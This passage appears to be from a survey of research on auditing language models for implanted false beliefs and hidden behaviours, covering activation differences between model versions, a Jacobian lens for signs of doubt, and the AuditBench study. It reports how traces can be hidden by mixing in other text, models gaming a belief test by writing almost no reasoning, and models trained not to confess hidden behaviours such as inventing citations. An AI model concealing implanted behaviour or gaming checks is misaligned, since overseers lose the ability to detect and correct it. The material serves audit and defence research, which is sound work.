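An auditor who has the model from before the fine-tuning can avoid the question of belief and look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both versions and calculated

δ = average activation after − average activation before

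for each of the first five tokens. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the difference to be meaningless. Instead it usually pointed to the subject of the training.

They read the difference in two main ways. The first converts it into the words it most resembles, which for one cake model included "Culinary" and "masterful." The second adds a magnified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. When they did this and asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to explain how to bake a cake.

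They then gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. It investigated 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had false claims implanted by SDF. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, using the readings and five questions to each pair of models. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the readings described the training in detail for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

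Knowing the broad subject of a falsehood is much less useful than knowing the falsehood. An auditor who learns that someone has trained a model on baking knows to ask about baking, but still has to find the false temperature and recognize that it's wrong. The activation difference shares this limitation with other traces of alteration.

The method also requires a surviving copy of the earlier model, since it works by subtraction. A version older than the immediately preceding one can work too. The agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues used the model from before it had been trained to chat, which companies that publish weights sometimes also release. If a company keeps all its weights on its own servers, only that company, which may be the falsifier, can make the comparison.

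### Hiding the trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the training set is about the same subject, so a constant bias toward that subject improves the model's predictions during training. When they canceled the difference inside the fine-tuned models, the models became worse at predicting the synthetic documents. Two of the three models they tested this way also became better at predicting ordinary text.

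This suggests that the trace is easy to hide by mixing in text about other things. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened it considerably. With 40,000 pages, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. The added text sometimes weakens the implanted belief too. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the trace disappeared with the first 4,000 pages, but the belief also declined. The decline in belief was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

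Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages to prevent unwanted mentions of the claim, which presumably also made their models harder to inspect in this way.

Not every mixture works. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that adding ordinary chats only partly removed the traces of SDF and made the cake model's activations look even less natural. The written reasoning of such models also became less natural. Methods of comparing the two versions of a model are also improving. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the versions assign to words, including very unlikely ones, so it can work with a weaker trace. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to describe activations in sentences. In a test on models that had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, the description of the difference named the word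 for most of them.

### Looking for the word "false"

Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. To test the model without relying on its answers, they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an intermediate state is leading toward.

Qwen3-8B processes text in 36 layers, and only the state after the last one becomes a set of probabilities for the next word. The Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at an earlier layer would change each number at the end. With an average version of this table, *J*, one can approximate

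final state ≈ *J* × intermediate state

and convert the result into words in the usual way. Sutradhar and Roger took the ten highest-ranked words at each layer and counted those on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsity and confusion, such as "wrong," "bogus" and "misunderstanding." The table shows the average count just after the model had read a claim in the marked part of the prompt.

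| Model | Claim | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one claim | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | False claims from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Trained on many claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many claims | False | 0.013 |

The fourth row shows that the model could still produce signs of doubt after SDF. It responded to other people's falsehoods but not to its own, though its response was weaker than the original model's. This is some of the best evidence that SDF can change what a model represents as true.

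The result for the model trained on many claims is less clear. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the marking, the original model's count was 1.74, while the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. The training reduced signs of falsity by about 80% even where the model was not supposed to accept the claim. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave similar results, so a badly fitted lens probably doesn't explain the drop. The model may now accept statements in its prompt more readily in general, or it may represent doubt in a way these 50 words don't capture.

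The lens was also poor at predicting which false claims a model would keep defending. The model trained on many claims had a lower count than the original model and defended the claims much more often, still asserting them after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. But within the trained model, the correlation between a claim's count and how often the model defended it was only 0.03.

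*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the same lens to the difference between two versions of a model. This shows how the difference would affect the model's later output, which may be more informative than the words the difference resembles.

### Training a model to pass the test

When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a claim without citing the prompt, its belief score went up, but the score became weaker evidence that the model believed the claim.

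An invented example shows why. Suppose that a model that believes a claim passes a test 90% of the time and one that is only playing along passes 30% of the time. If both are equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability of belief to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If training teaches the model that is playing along to pass 90% of the time too, the probability after a pass is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. The test then no longer provides information, even though more models pass it.

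Something like this happened in the researchers' early attempts. In one run, the model achieved a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, so it had no place to mention the prompt. In another, 17% of the rewarded responses did not show genuine belief.

The Jacobian lens is more trustworthy here because it was not part of the reward. After the reward training, the model's count of falsity words for false claims stayed low, and the model tended to defend claims with higher counts less often (a correlation of −0.37). If a developer trained models to produce low counts, the lens would lose its value in the same way. An outside auditor usually can't know which tests a developer has trained against, which is a good reason to keep some tests private.

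### Searching without knowing the subject

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which claim they were testing, but an auditor of a commercial model would not. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to study this harder problem in *AuditBench*. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. These are behaviors rather than false claims, but the researchers implanted them in half of the models with synthetic documents. They used example conversations for the other half, and then trained every model not to confess.

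An AI agent investigated each model without knowing what it was looking for and submitted ten guesses. One correct guess counted as success, a generous standard. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only use ordinary chat.

In the best additional tool, a second model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58% overall, and to more than 80% for the models trained on synthetic documents. Those models had learned their behavior from documents, so they tended to write similar ones when given an opening.

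Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% for models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations, and they slightly lowered success with the stronger training against confession. A tool meant to make the models more honest reduced overall success to 22%, because the models began reporting faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those faults.

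The agent also contributed to the failures. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it could have done so without the second model's help. In other runs it saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it read a description of a model that became steadily more enthusiastic and decided that the model was flattering the user. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, and a stronger model might do considerably better.

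Sutradhar and Roger looked for side effects by asking models whether things were real or fictional. For invented things, the original model gave "real" an average probability of less than 1%, while models trained by SDF on a single claim gave it 34%. The trained models remained just as confident about real things. Although Sutradhar and Roger did not design these questions for auditing, an auditor could use them without knowing what the implanted claim was about, but would need to know how an unaltered model of the same kind usually answers.

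*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small part of the suspect model on a fixed set of examples, which can bring out hidden behavior even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this method with the other tools.

All of these success rates come from models that researchers fine-tuned on a narrow subject. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method strongly affects how easily an implanted trait can be read, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on such models may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. And if a developer put a falsehood into the original training text, there would be no earlier version of the model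 without it.
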